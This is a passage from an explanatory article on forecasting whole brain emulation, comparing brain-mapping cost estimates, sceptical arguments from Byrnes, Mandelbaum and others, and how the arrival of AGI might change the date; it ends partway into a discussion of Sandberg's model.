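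The lower figure comes from expansion microscopy. LICONN, the most advanced version that labels tissue densely enough to trace every neuron, imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours. At that speed a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years, far more than with electron microscopes. According to the memo, the delay comes from the microscope, not the tissue preparation. A faster design, ExA-SPIM, collects image data 56 times as quickly, which would reduce the total to 16,000 microscope-years. ExA-SPIM microscopes cost $175,000 to $250,000 each, so buying 16,000 at the higher price, enough to finish in a year, would cost $4 billion.

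| Estimate | Method | Microscope-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons | Mouse connectome × 1,000, at current prices | Not given | About $100 billion |
| LessWrong memo | Electron microscopes | 190,000 | About $100 billion |
| LessWrong memo | Expansion with current LICONN microscopes | 900,000 | Not given |
| LessWrong memo | Expansion with microscopes 56 times faster | 16,000 | About $4 billion |

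The low estimate depends almost entirely on that factor of 56. At the same $250,000 per microscope-year, 900,000 microscope-years would cost $225 billion, more than twice Schons's figure. On its own, the faster microscope doesn't yet have enough resolution to trace every neuron. The memo's author assumes that engineers could pair it with LICONN's tissue preparation without slowing it down.

The two estimates also cover different costs. Schons scales up a whole mapping project, including tissue processing, storage and computing, while $4 billion is roughly the price of the microscopes. According to the memo, a one-year scan would also need 1,000 to 2,000 full-time laboratory workers, and costs rise in proportion to the number of times technicians stain and image the tissue. Each round shows four to six proteins, so an emulation that required data on twenty would take four or five rounds, raising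 the $4 billion to between $16 billion and $20 billion.

Whichever estimate is closer, a project could pay for a complete human scan and then discover that it had failed to record a protein that mattered. Scanning destroys the brain, so the team couldn't go back for the missing data. The memo's author therefore expects researchers to scan and emulate at least one complete mouse brain first, and plausibly many. Because a team has to know what to look for before it scans, there is a practical limit to how far it can copy a brain without understanding it.

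### Dates for a fly, a mouse and a human

Schons's dates for emulating mouse and human brains also depend on researchers first succeeding with a brain of fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a larval zebrafish's. He calls his figures "optimistic".

| Brain | Date of first convincing emulation | Cost | Allowance for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | Three to eight years after 2026 | About $100 million | Not given |
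| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Easily ten times the cost and ten more years |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | Easily ten times the cost and 20 to 50 more years |

Schons based the first date on dozens of conversations with experts and on his own guesses from technological trends. He thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of data that combine recordings of neural activity with a map of the wiring in the same animal. Researchers from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google have recorded 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish while it performed tasks, and then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Schons would spend the $100 million to produce such datasets routinely, from many adult insects or young fish, so that modellers could test which data improve an emulation.

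He has no equivalent plan for recording every neuron in larger brains. He expects researchers to rely increasingly on inferring a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules, an approach he calls speculative and "surprisingly underexplored". Cheaper mapping supplies more structural data for this, but it doesn't show that the inference will work. The human date is therefore much less certain than it might seem from the fall in mapping costs.

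Schons's date also depends on brain mapping becoming several times cheaper. He expects the whole human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars in the late 2040s, but he estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion in current prices. Mapping costs could easily fall far enough in twenty years, particularly if something like the faster light microscope works.

Schons allows for error only towards later dates and higher costs, so the late 2040s is best read as an early possibility, not as a median. Adding the 20 to 50 years he allows gives a range from the late 2060s to the late 2090s. That range includes the Metaculus date of 2073 and starts after Sandberg's conditional median of 2064, so Schons is closer to the other forecasters than his headline date suggests. The whole range is earlier than 2125, the median date from the survey of neuroscientists.

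*Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* broadly accepts Schons's dates, but it quotes them and relies on the same underlying report, so it adds little independent support. The author also takes the dates to describe a brain with fixed synapses, which could not form new memories. But Schons lists changes in wiring due to activity among the things that any viable emulation must include. He says explicitly that he is not forecasting a copy of a particular person. He expects modellers to combine data from many individuals, which would make the first human emulation generic, and he gives no date for one that preserves a person's memories and personality.

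## The case that emulation is a century away or will not work

Sceptics about human brain emulation make three claims. Some say that engineers can't copy a brain until they understand how it works. Others say that nobody can measure a brain well enough to copy it. Still others say that emulation would fail in principle, however far the science advanced. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others, and each affects a forecast differently.

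### Whether copying requires understanding

Hanson's argument for copying a brain depends on scientists finding a good enough model of each type of cell or synapse. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's algorithms because they matter for AI safety, doubts that they can do so without also working out what the parts are for. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), he compares two programs. Hanson's would be a vast list of neurons, giving each one's properties and its synaptic connections to other neurons. Byrnes's preferred program would look like unusually complicated machine-learning software, with recognisable learning algorithms and sensibly named variables. A scan of a person's brain would supply the numbers that those algorithms had learned over her life. Writing that software would require reverse engineering, which means working out what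 each part of the brain does and how.

One of his examples is the release of milk. When young animals suckle, certain neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and send a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into her blood. Because neither synapses nor electrical junctions link these neurons, the physiologist Gareth Leng and others spent decades finding out how they keep time. Leng's 2008 computer model finally reproduced the bursts. In it, the cells release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, the branches through which neurons normally receive signals, and these chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue. A map of synapses would have shown no connection between the cells. The cells were also unusually easy to study, and everyone knew which behaviour the model had to produce, two advantages that the builders of an emulation would often lack. Someone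 who only wanted the behaviour could have written a rule that releases a pulse every few minutes during suckling.

In another example, an animal that eats something and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that food, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. Adaikkan and Rosenblum found a likely mechanism in 2015. A new taste starts two chemical processes in neurons of the insular cortex. They begin 15 to 30 minutes later, and one ends after about three hours and the other after about eight. If a laboratory measured how these neurons respond to the last few seconds of input, the data would seem to make no sense, because the same input would produce different results depending on what the animal ate that morning. An emulation could do without food aversions, but Byrnes suspects that similar slow processes affect ordinary thinking. A concept seems easier to use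 if one thought about it three hours ago than if one last thought about it yesterday.

Byrnes also questions whether copying the brain would take any less work than understanding it. Copying would be much quicker if the brain had a few types of component arranged into many different circuits, because researchers could model the components without understanding the circuits. But some components are strange, such as junctions in the thalamus that join three neurons instead of two, with one of the three sending its output through its dendrites. Byrnes suspects that there are about as many types of component as there are circuits to understand. He puts the number of circuits at no more than the low thousands, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which must specify the whole body as well as the brain.

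The most serious difficulty is knowing when a model is complete. If a simulated brain behaves wrongly and its builders don't know what its parts do, they can't tell which omission caused the fault. For instance, they may have left out gene activity in the cell nucleus without knowing whether it matters.

Hanson answers some of this in *The Age of Em*, which Byrnes quotes. He argues that because evolution shaped brains to process signals reliably, the physical features that carry signals should be largely isolated from everything else in the tissue. Artificial ears and eyes work because engineers could find those features and ignore the rest. This is a good reason to think that most of the brain's chemistry is irrelevant to thought, but it doesn't show that the relevant part is simple. The oxytocin that spreads between cells is itself a signal, although it doesn't travel across synapses. Hanson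 also allows plenty of time, since he expects scientists to understand how cells process signals "within a millennium at the most".

A more practical answer is that builders could test as they go instead of waiting until they have a whole brain. They could check a model of one small region against recordings from that region, and correct it before going on to the next. Leng's model succeeded in roughly this way. But builders can do this only where they have good recordings.

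A commenter on Byrnes's post proposes avoiding the low-level biology. Researchers would fill a laboratory with cameras and sensors, collect enormous amounts of data on a mouse, and train an artificial neural network until it controlled a virtual mouse just as the brain controls the real one. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a similar model, an "embodied digital twin", which researchers would build mainly from behaviour, neural recordings and body measurements. Nobody would have to study every type of receptor, but the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation, and it would lack any memory that had never affected the recorded behaviour or brain activity.

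Large sums now depend on whether this kind of training works for brains. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink have released or begun building such models, according to *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), a report from the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. The report covers a debate between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault over whether a model that predicts brain activity will also help explain it. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, expect AI to help bring about a new, "functionally grounded" definition of understanding the brain. A looser definition would make Byrnes's requirement easier to satisfy in name, but builders would still have to find out what a faulty model had left out.

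Byrnes agrees with Hanson's side that the first step is to map a human brain, and he considers this the hard, slow and expensive part. His view that emulation also requires understanding the brain may therefore add little delay, if neuroscientists reverse-engineer the brain while others map it. He says he would like to be wrong about needing that understanding, because a copy that nobody understood would be hard to modify into something dangerous. Wishful thinking is therefore unlikely to explain his pessimism.

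### Whether anyone can measure a brain well enough

Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and her co-authors (2026), in *Building digital twin brains at the limits of measurement*, define a digital twin brain as a model of one specific person's brain that scientists keep updating with new measurements. According to the university's press release, *How close are we to building a digital copy*, they propose a "measurement-defined emulation scale" that judges a model by how detailed, complete and easy to update its measurements are, instead of by its number of neurons.

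A 2024 project shows why the number of neurons is a poor guide to progress. *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes how researchers ran a network of up to 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, fitted to a person's MRI scans. The network reproduced some features of a resting brain's activity. But MRI can't show individual neurons, so the researchers could not have known how that person's neurons were connected. Electron microscopes can show this, but the largest human sample the article mentions, also from 2024, was about one cubic millimetre of cortex, or roughly a millionth of a brain.

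Zhang and her co-authors therefore expect scientists to combine several imperfect methods. Electron microscopy would map small regions in detail, statistical maps would estimate the cell types and circuits elsewhere, and MRI would supply the individual's overall anatomy. This might be enough to emulate a generic human brain, but it is much less promising for copying a particular person. Most neuroscientists think long-term memories are stored mainly in particular connections and their strengths, and a statistical map would replace almost all of these with typical values.

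Those who expect emulation sooner can reply that a digital twin has to meet a harder standard, because it must keep up with a living brain, whereas an emulation only has to match the brain at the moment of preservation. Technicians can therefore cut up the preserved tissue and image all of it, which they could never do to a living patient. This reply holds for structure, but dead tissue has no activity to record. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that estimating a model's values from structure alone "leaves many degrees of freedom unconstrained", meaning that many different models would fit the same scan.

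Brain recording has improved steadily, but too slowly for emulation to arrive soon. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, identifies experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Nobody has yet recorded an entire brain of any species at the level of single cells, although the summary says the capacity to collect data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s.

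That rate allows a rough forecast. By Schons's figures, complete recordings would take about 700 times today's best capacity for a mouse and about 860,000 times for a human. If capacity grows fivefold per decade, the number of decades needed is

log(700) / log(5) ≈ 4.1 for a mouse, and log(860,000) / log(5) ≈ 8.5 for a human.

Counting from 2026, recordings of a whole mouse brain would arrive in about 2067 and of a whole human brain in about 2111. The surveyed neuroscientists' median dates for emulation were 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. The dates may be close by coincidence, and the trend could easily speed up or run into physical limits, since light doesn't travel far through brain tissue. But someone with no doubts about emulation in principle can still arrive at a date about a century away if she believes that it requires complete recordings and that recording will improve at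 its past rate. Schons expects modellers to avoid the wait by inferring activity from structure.

In *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, MIT's McGovern Institute asked six of its researchers about uploading, and they disagreed about how much can be inferred. Davy Deng, a doctoral student, says that a wiring diagram alone isn't enough to simulate a brain. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and images of the whole nervous system while the animal behaves. That may be feasible in the transparent worm he studies, but nobody can do it in a person. Jeffrey Brown, also a doctoral student, points out that there is no agreement on what data would be good enough.

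Ila Fiete, who directs a computational neuroscience centre at MIT, is more hopeful. She cites early studies that inferred what individual neurons do by combining the connectome with existing knowledge of a circuit. She says the challenge will be doing this for a whole brain, because nobody knows what most of its circuits do. These studies support Byrnes, because they used knowledge of the circuit to make up for missing measurements, and a team that refused to reverse-engineer the brain would need to measure more of it.

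Other neuroscientists expect faster progress. In *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, an article for the Allen Institute, Muir (2026) says scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years, and that human emulation "might happen in our lifetime".

Despite its name, Stanford University's Digital Brain Project should barely change anyone's forecast of emulation, even if it succeeds. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes the aim as a predictive model that would help with research and treatment, and such a model could work whether emulation was thirty years away or impossible. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on the results.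 The team will use functional MRI, which measures the flow and oxygenation of blood, and magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields of active brain tissue. Both methods combine the activity of very many cells. The Transmitter also reports that questions remain about the project's usefulness and feasibility.

### How the slowest prerequisite sets the date

Forecasters can also go wrong by leaving out a technology that emulation requires. Alstott (2014) argues in *Will We Hit a Wall?* that emulation depends on a complex network of technologies and that most forecasters consider only a fraction of them. The rest may include bottlenecks, technologies that develop slowly enough to hold up everything else.

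If emulation requires n technologies, and they arrive at times T₁ to Tₙ, then it can't arrive before the latest of them:

T(emulation) ≥ max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ).

Suppose emulation requires five technologies, and each has an 80% chance of being ready by 2060. If their chances are independent, the probability that all five are ready is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A forecaster who knew of only three would calculate 0.8³, or about 51%. She could be right about each of the three and still be too optimistic. Assuming independence exaggerates the effect, because the same funding or advances in computing might speed up all five. But unless the technologies always arrive together, each extra requirement lowers the probability.

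A technology can be a bottleneck even if another takes longer to develop. Suppose chemists need 10 years to develop a better dye, physiologists then need 20 years to record brains with it, and modellers need 10 more to use the recordings. Meanwhile, engineers need 25 years to build a fast enough scanner. Emulation would take 40 years. Halving the time for the scanner would make no difference, but getting the dye five years sooner would bring emulation five years closer. A forecaster could easily overlook the dye because it takes less than half as long to develop as the scanner.

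Alstott argues that people can predict bottlenecks even from noisy forecasts. In the example, even if each estimate were off by three years, the sequence that begins with the dye would take at least 31 years and the scanner at most 28. Researchers who identify a bottleneck early also know where extra effort would bring emulation closer.

The same reasoning limits how much the falling cost of brain mapping should change a forecast. If recording or modelling is the bottleneck, a cheap connectome in 2035 would bring emulation closer only by helping with those tasks. An optimist can reply that researchers often find alternatives to a slow technology. If either of two methods would work, the faster one determines when emulation arrives, so a forecaster who overlooks alternatives will be too pessimistic. Schons's plan to infer activity from structure would be one such alternative.

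### Whether emulation could fail in principle

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues for deeper doubts in *Everything and More* (2022), published in the *Journal of Philosophy*. He is concerned with phenomenal consciousness, which is the felt side of experience, such as what it is like to see green. Many philosophers are functionalists, who define a mental state by the role it plays. On this view, a belief is a state that perception causes and that combines with desires to produce action. If functionalism is true of the whole mind, a computer could have one. Mandelbaum's argument has seven steps:

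1. Emulation is attractive because builders would supposedly need only the connectome, without understanding the whole brain.
2. If the connectome were enough, differences at a finer scale than the neuron would make no difference to a person's psychology.
3. They do make a difference. Chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine change how neurons behave, and drugs can make people sleepy or excited without changing the wiring.
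4. So either the functions that matter operate at a finer scale, or experience depends on the biological material itself.
5. If they operate at a finer scale, builders will need much more data and knowledge. If they had to copy every molecule, the project would be out of reach for the foreseeable future.
6. If experience depends on biology, a copy running on a computer would not be conscious.
7. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, and on many theories nothing can have beliefs without desires. An unconscious copy might therefore want nothing and believe nothing.

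Mandelbaum concludes that copies of the connectome might be "giant calculators" that nobody would know how to motivate. He considers it a serious possibility that experience depends on biology, but doesn't claim that it does.

Part of the support for that theory comes from a 1960 experiment by George Sperling, who briefly showed people twelve letters in three rows of four. When he signalled a row just after the letters disappeared, people could name three or four letters from it, whichever row he chose. Without a signal, they could name only three or four of the twelve. The philosopher Ned Block infers that they consciously saw all the letters but could use only a few, a phenomenon called overflow. If so, being conscious of something can't just mean being able to report it or reason about it. A functionalist can answer that every letter was available for report until the signal came, since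 the signal could have picked out any row. Mandelbaum acknowledges that researchers dispute how to interpret such experiments.

The first step of Mandelbaum's argument doesn't fit Sandberg and Bostrom's proposal. They never claimed that a wiring diagram would be enough, and most of the experts at their workshop favoured more detailed models. The fifth step moves quickly from needing detail finer than the neuron to needing every molecule, though there are several levels in between. Leng's model of the oxytocin cells had to include chemicals that a connectome omits, but it didn't track individual molecules. Mandelbaum also cites Sandberg as giving emulation a 50% chance by 2064, but leaves out Sandberg's condition that emulation arrives at all, so the forecast he criticises is more optimistic than the one Sandberg made.

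Hanson replied to the seventh step that employers never know whether their workers' beliefs and motivations are real or fake, and don't need to. Teachers and armies manage without this knowledge too. An emulation that behaved like a motivated worker would get the work done, whether or not it felt anything.

One of Mandelbaum's former students objected that Hanson had misread the paper. On the student's reading, Mandelbaum argues that a copy of the connectome would behave differently from the original person, not that it would act exactly the same but have no feelings. Overflow is meant to show that feelings don't depend on the connectome alone. The tendency to seek some things and avoid others requires feelings, so the copy would lack it. Mandelbaum's text supports this reading, since he imagines an energetic person whose copy is "a sickly sloth". The student still thought the argument probably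 fails.

If the student is right, Hanson's reply doesn't address the argument, but the argument is also a weaker objection to emulation. A sluggish copy of an energetic person is a failed emulation because it doesn't reproduce her behaviour, and its builders could see that they had left something out. To show that no better model could succeed, Mandelbaum would have to argue that a computer can't reproduce the effects of the missing biology, but he grants for the sake of argument that all neural events are computable. His paper therefore gives good reasons to think that a copy of the wiring alone would fail, and weaker reasons to think that a behaviourally accurate copy would not be conscious.

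A stronger reason to think emulation could never work is that the brain may lack scale separation, in which case no model coarser than its molecules would be accurate enough. The effects of serotonin and dopamine show that chemistry matters, but not that an emulation must model individual molecules, since it might need only the concentration of each chemical in each place.

Some researchers doubt that brains compute at all. Two neuroscientists and a philosopher debated the question in The Transmitter's podcast episode *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (2026). Emulation might still be possible even if brains don't compute, because it requires only that a computer can simulate the brain's changes closely enough. Meteorologists can model a storm, for example, though a storm doesn't compute anything.

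None of the six McGovern researchers calls uploading impossible, and several have doubts mainly about consciousness. Alan Jasanoff finds it hard to imagine how anyone could upload a brain with present knowledge, and says even a complete map of the brain's neurons and their interactions wouldn't easily explain why we feel things. Caitlin Lienkaemper accepts that a very detailed simulation could in theory be conscious, but says scientists have no agreed way to measure consciousness. Catherine Liang thinks emulation may become a reality if consciousness depends mainly on how the brain is organised. Fiete thinks transferring consciousness could be possible. The last three views aren't fully independent, because Liang and Lienkaemper work in Fiete's laboratory.

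### Which claims delay emulation and which rule it out

| Claim | Effect on the date | Effect on the chance of it ever arriving |
|---|---|---|
| Builders must first understand the brain | Later, if understanding takes longer than mapping | Small, unless the brain is too complicated to understand |
| Nobody can yet measure enough of a human brain | Later, until instruments improve | Lower only if some necessary measurement is physically impossible |
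| Forecasts omit a slow prerequisite | Later | None, unless the prerequisite never arrives |
| The model needs detail at a finer scale than the neuron | Later, because it needs more data | Lower, because computers may never be powerful enough |
| The brain has no scale separation | Not applicable | Close to zero |
| Consciousness requires biology | None, if behaviour is the test | Close to zero, if the copy must be conscious |

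The earlier reader, for example, gives emulation a 60% chance of being feasible in principle, and therefore a 24% chance of arriving by 2064 and a 48% chance of ever arriving. If Byrnes and Zhang persuade her that everything will take fifty years longer, she will reach 24% in 2114 instead, but her chance of its ever arriving will still be 48%. If she decides instead that the brain may well lack scale separation, and halves her 60% to 30%, the other two chances also halve, to 12% by 2064 and 24% ever.

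If Mandelbaum persuades her only that there is an even chance that consciousness requires biology, she should keep her original figures, as long as they refer to an emulation that behaves like the original. But she should put the chance that a conscious emulation will ever exist at no more than half of 48%, or 24%.

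## The case that the date depends on progress in artificial intelligence

Most of the forecasts so far assume that people will do the remaining research at roughly the present pace. Some forecasters reject that assumption. If AI systems can soon do most scientific work, decades of neuroscience might take a few years, so a date for emulation means little until the forecaster also says when such AI will arrive. Such AI is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). A report for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), defines AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields.

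### How long emulation would take after AGI

*Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* gives the most detailed version of the argument. Its author expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, or around 2031 to 2036. The author accepts Schons's late 2040s as an early date for emulation without AGI, and so thinks AGI will almost certainly come first. This assumes that funding stays modest. Emulation research probably receives only tens of millions of dollars a year, and fewer than 500 people work on it. Spending on the scale of the AI industry could bring emulation forward, but the author doubts anyone will spend that much before AGI arrives.

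If AGI arrived tomorrow, the author thinks three steps would still take months each.

| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take physical time | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the rules by which neurons respond and change | Choosing experiments; replacing some of them with molecular simulations | Growing neurons in dishes, at one to three months a batch | 3–12 months |
| Testing the method on a mouse | Tracing neurons; building and correcting the model | Scanning the brain, and scanning another if the first test fails | 2–4 months |
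| Scanning a human brain | Tracing neurons and proofreading | Fixing, slicing, expanding, staining and imaging the tissue | 2–4 months |

The steps mostly have to happen in order. A mouse test means little without some rules for the neurons, and the human scan has to come after the mouse test. Money shortens only some of the work. A laboratory could image a brain in one month instead of twelve by buying twelve times as many microscopes, but the chemical preparation would still take at least several weeks.

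The three steps add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo's text gives a very optimistic total of roughly six months, which would require simulations to replace most experiments, every step to work the first time, and about $10 billion of equipment. The text also says the work could easily take more than a year, and the opening summary says "several years". The longer estimate seems more realistic, because a cautious team would want to watch an emulated animal's behaviour for a long time and might test the method on monkeys too.

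The argument also has a gap, because the author counts the months from AGI but assumes an AI so capable that tracing, modelling and experimental design take almost no time. Such an AI would be a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. If superintelligence arrives several years after AGI, emulation would also take several years longer.

AGI could also remove one of the main reasons for building an emulation, because ordinary AI would do the same work far more cheaply. The author estimates that each emulated person would need 10,000 to 40,000 advanced AI chips, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, and think at most about five times as fast as a human. People who hope to survive as emulations would still want the technology, but a forecaster has to consider whether they could pay for it.

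### Dalrymple's plan for uploads before 2040

Some researchers have instead looked for ways to achieve emulation before AGI. In 2023 David Dalrymple, who had earlier led an international project on the nervous system of *C. elegans*, presented a plan in a talk called *Rethinking Uploading Given 10-year AI Timelines*. The plan appealed to people worried about AI because copies of safety researchers might work much faster than the originals. Dalrymple called it the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, "given unlimited funding", so the date was not a median forecast.

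The talk took place at a workshop near Oxford. According to the organisers' report, Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the plan relied on expansion microscopy, with fluorescent antibodies to show the receptors at each synapse. Machines would slice the brain and distribute the pieces among many microscopes. Researchers would experiment on slices of human brain and on organoids (small clusters of human neurons grown in a laboratory) to learn how structure relates to activity. AI would then use the scan to fill in the values the model needed.

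Dalrymple discussed the plan with Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the host, Jacob, in an online dialogue, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (davidad is Dalrymple's online name). He began by arguing that a scan can ignore most of the chemistry inside the cell. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond faster still. In that time, chemicals can travel only the distance across a synapse, so all other fast signals must be electrical. Voltage differences in tissue exist only across membranes, so the processing behind fast thought must depend on synapses and membranes.

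He did not conclude that the shapes of the neurons would be enough. Membranes contain many kinds of protein that convert chemical signals into electrical ones, and he expected at least dozens of kinds to behave differently enough to matter. He gave about a 70% chance that measuring them would be a "blocker" for the project.

Thiergart doubted that the argument from speed ruled out glia, the brain cells other than neurons, because glia can alter synapses and how fast neurons conduct signals. Dalrymple gave glia about a 30% chance of being a blocker. He added that glia probably compute with their own membrane proteins, and that the scan would include them anyway.

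They also disagreed about how much researchers could learn from small systems. Dalrymple wanted to record every neuron in a living organoid, scan it, and check whether a model built from the scan reproduced the recording. Thiergart thought this would help develop the technology, but she also thought organoids might lack processes that exist only in a whole brain. She pointed out that attempts to emulate *C. elegans* had taken longer than experts predicted, though few people had worked on them and they had little funding. Sandberg had proposed testing the method without any tissue. Researchers would disguise an artificial neural network as a biological one, produce a fake scan of it, and see whether their software could recover the original network. This would show whether the software worked on known features, but not whether the scan of a real brain had missed something.

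The participants also considered which parts of the plan AI could speed up, and ranked them from the earliest to the latest:

1. Turning images into a connectome, which deep learning had begun to speed up in 2017.
2. Modelling the brain's activity from the connectome.
3. Choosing where to point the microscope, so that it collects more information with less light.
4. Designing the microscopes and the machines that prepare samples.
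5. Planning the manufacture of a huge number of microscopes and keeping them in repair.

Modelling comes second in this ranking, whereas the 2026 memo describes it as possibly the slowest step even after AGI. Much of the difference comes from what the model is supposed to do. The ranking covers models of activity in a brain with fixed connections. The memo also calls for modelling the rules by which synapses change over hours and days, and hardly any data on those rules exist yet.

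A commenter on the dialogue raised the same problem, suggesting that Dalrymple's argument from speed might cover a three-second reaction but that five minutes of hard thinking may depend on slower changes. Dalrymple replied that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. He also didn't think uploads would save the world from dangerous AI even if they could learn, and said this was part of the reason he was "not in fact pursuing uploading these days". His change of plan is therefore mainly evidence about how useful uploads would be, not about when they could exist.

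Dalrymple had already moved to a different project at ARIA, a British government research agency. By 2026 he was working on formal tools that would let trustworthy AI systems prove things to one another, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast page *Alignment with Awakening*. His uploading plan received far less money than it assumed. The 2023 workshop's largest grant was $3,000, for a survey of ways to image neurons, synapses and membrane proteins. The technology for overcoming his main obstacle has improved, but repeated staining can still show only 20 or so proteins, fewer than the dozens he thought would matter.

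Another speaker at the workshop, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome, was more optimistic. According to the Foresight Institute, he discussed uploading a human within five years. He thought that transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, could learn the "structural language" of the brain, and that scanning a brain would take a year and cost less than $100 million. More than three years later, language models have improved enormously, but nobody has a complete map of even a mouse brain.

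### How much AI forecasts differ

Anyone who thinks the date of emulation depends on AGI needs a forecast of AGI, and experts disagree about that too. The memo's forecast of five to ten years is fairly short, but Sarma and colleagues report that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the top AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years of early 2026. They also cite Katja Grace and colleagues' survey of thousands of AI researchers, which found a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task.

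The survey dates from 2023, before much of the recent progress, and its median date was 13 years earlier than the previous year's survey had given. The researchers might well name an even earlier date now. The two forecasts are also about different events, because a system could do most economically valuable work without being better than people at everything.

Definitions matter even more within the survey. The median date for the full automation of labour, which requires businesses to adopt the machines as well as someone to invent them, was 2116, 69 years after the median for high-level machine intelligence. Emulation probably needs something between the two. An AI that could only read and write would help a great deal with modelling, but a person or machine would still have to prepare and scan the tissue. A forecaster who uses a published date for "AGI" may therefore be using the date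 of the wrong event.

Sarma and colleagues find that definitions explain only part of the disagreement. People with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. So if the date of emulation depends on progress in AI, much of the disagreement about emulation becomes an unresolved disagreement about AI.

### Two forecasters who agree about the brain

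An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Ana and Ben both think that emulation needs 60 more years of research at the 2026 pace, so without AGI they would both expect it in 2086. They also agree that AGI would make the remaining research ten times as fast. But Ana expects AGI in 2032 and Ben in 2070.

If AGI arrives in year A and multiplies the pace of research by s, then

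date of emulation = A + (60 − (A − 2026)) / s.

Ana expects AGI in 2032, when six years of the work will be done and 54 will remain. AGI would cut those 54 years to 5.4, so she expects emulation in about 2037. Ben expects AGI in 2070, when only 16 years of work will remain. AGI would cut those to 1.6, so he expects emulation in about 2072. Their dates for emulation are about 34 years apart, although they agree on everything about the brain.

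With AGI dates of 2030 and 2047, which are closer to the published ones, the same formula gives emulation dates of about 2036 and 2051. Disagreement about AI could therefore explain a gap of around 15 years between forecasters, and more if one of them expects AGI long after the survey's median.

Suppose Carla agrees with Ana and Ben about the brain but can't decide between them about AI, and gives each a 50% chance of being right. She then puts half her probability around 2037 and half around 2072. Her median could fall anywhere in between, perhaps in 2055, a year in which she thinks emulation is very unlikely to arrive. She would tell people much more by giving both dates and saying what each depends on.

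### Whether AI can make up for missing data

The usual reply is that faster thinking doesn't help much when the necessary facts are missing. Schons, in his essay for Asimov Press, expects AI to speed up some parts of the work enormously, but doubts that the gains will multiply through "dozens of sequential dependencies and failure modes". Chemistry and physics limit how fast tissue can be handled, and people acquire much of the necessary skill through years of practice. Unexpected discoveries could also add work, for example if modelling a neuron turned out to require hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few.

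AI has helped most where the data already exist. Tracing software can follow a neuron through a stack of images because the images show where it goes, but no software can measure a protein that nobody stained. Brain scans of living people don't supply the missing data, because they average over many cells. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* points out that many different rules for synapses could produce the same averages.

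Work on *C. elegans* also suggests that wiring may be a poor substitute for recordings. At the 2023 workshop, Barry Bentley reported that synapses directly connect only about 1% of the pairs of neurons whose activity is correlated. Intermediate neurons may link some of the other pairs, so the wiring may explain more of the correlations than the 1% figure implies. But Bentley thinks that signals outside synapses account for a significant part of the rest.

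AI could still reduce the amount of data researchers need. In the 2023 dialogue, Thiergart suggested that it might fill the gaps between sparse samples of tissue. Dalrymple hoped that the size of a synapse and the type of cell would predict which receptors were present. Researchers could then stain samples from each brain area, learn the pattern, and scan the rest with a faster method that shows only shape. But they would first have to measure the receptors to find out whether the pattern exists. Another participant worried that researchers might keep adjusting a model until it fitted the data, without noticing that it was wrong. A more powerful AI could make that mistake easier to make, because it could find a good fit for almost any model.

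The reply is a good reason to expect some delay after AGI, but not necessarily decades. Much of the data is missing because few people have had the money to collect it, and AGI with enough robots could run many experiments at once. The memo puts the cost of a million measurements of how neurons change at about $100 million, and of a hundred million measurements at $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many an emulation would need. Schons and the memo's author largely agree about the chemistry. They differ more over how much of the remaining time will be spent waiting for the chemistry, and how much raising money and training people.

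In the example, this is a disagreement about s, the factor by which AGI speeds up research. If physical work limits AGI to doubling the pace of research, Ana's date moves from 2037 to 2059 and Ben's from 2072 to 2078, which shrinks the gap between them from 34 years to 19. If AGI doesn't speed up the research at all, both expect emulation in 2086, and their disagreement about AI no longer affects the date.

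## Which assumptions separate the forecasts, and the evidence on each

A claim is a crux if changing one's mind about it would change one's forecast. Sandberg's 2014 model is a good place to look for cruxes because each of its assumptions is a number or formula that readers can replace with their own.

### The inputs to Sandberg's model

In the model, emulation arrives when the last of its three requirements does, whether that is an affordable computer, a scanning method or the neuroscience to interpret the scan:

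T(emulation) = max(T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience)).

For each of his 100,000 scenarios, Sandberg set the inputs as follows.

| Input | How Sandberg set it |
|---|---|
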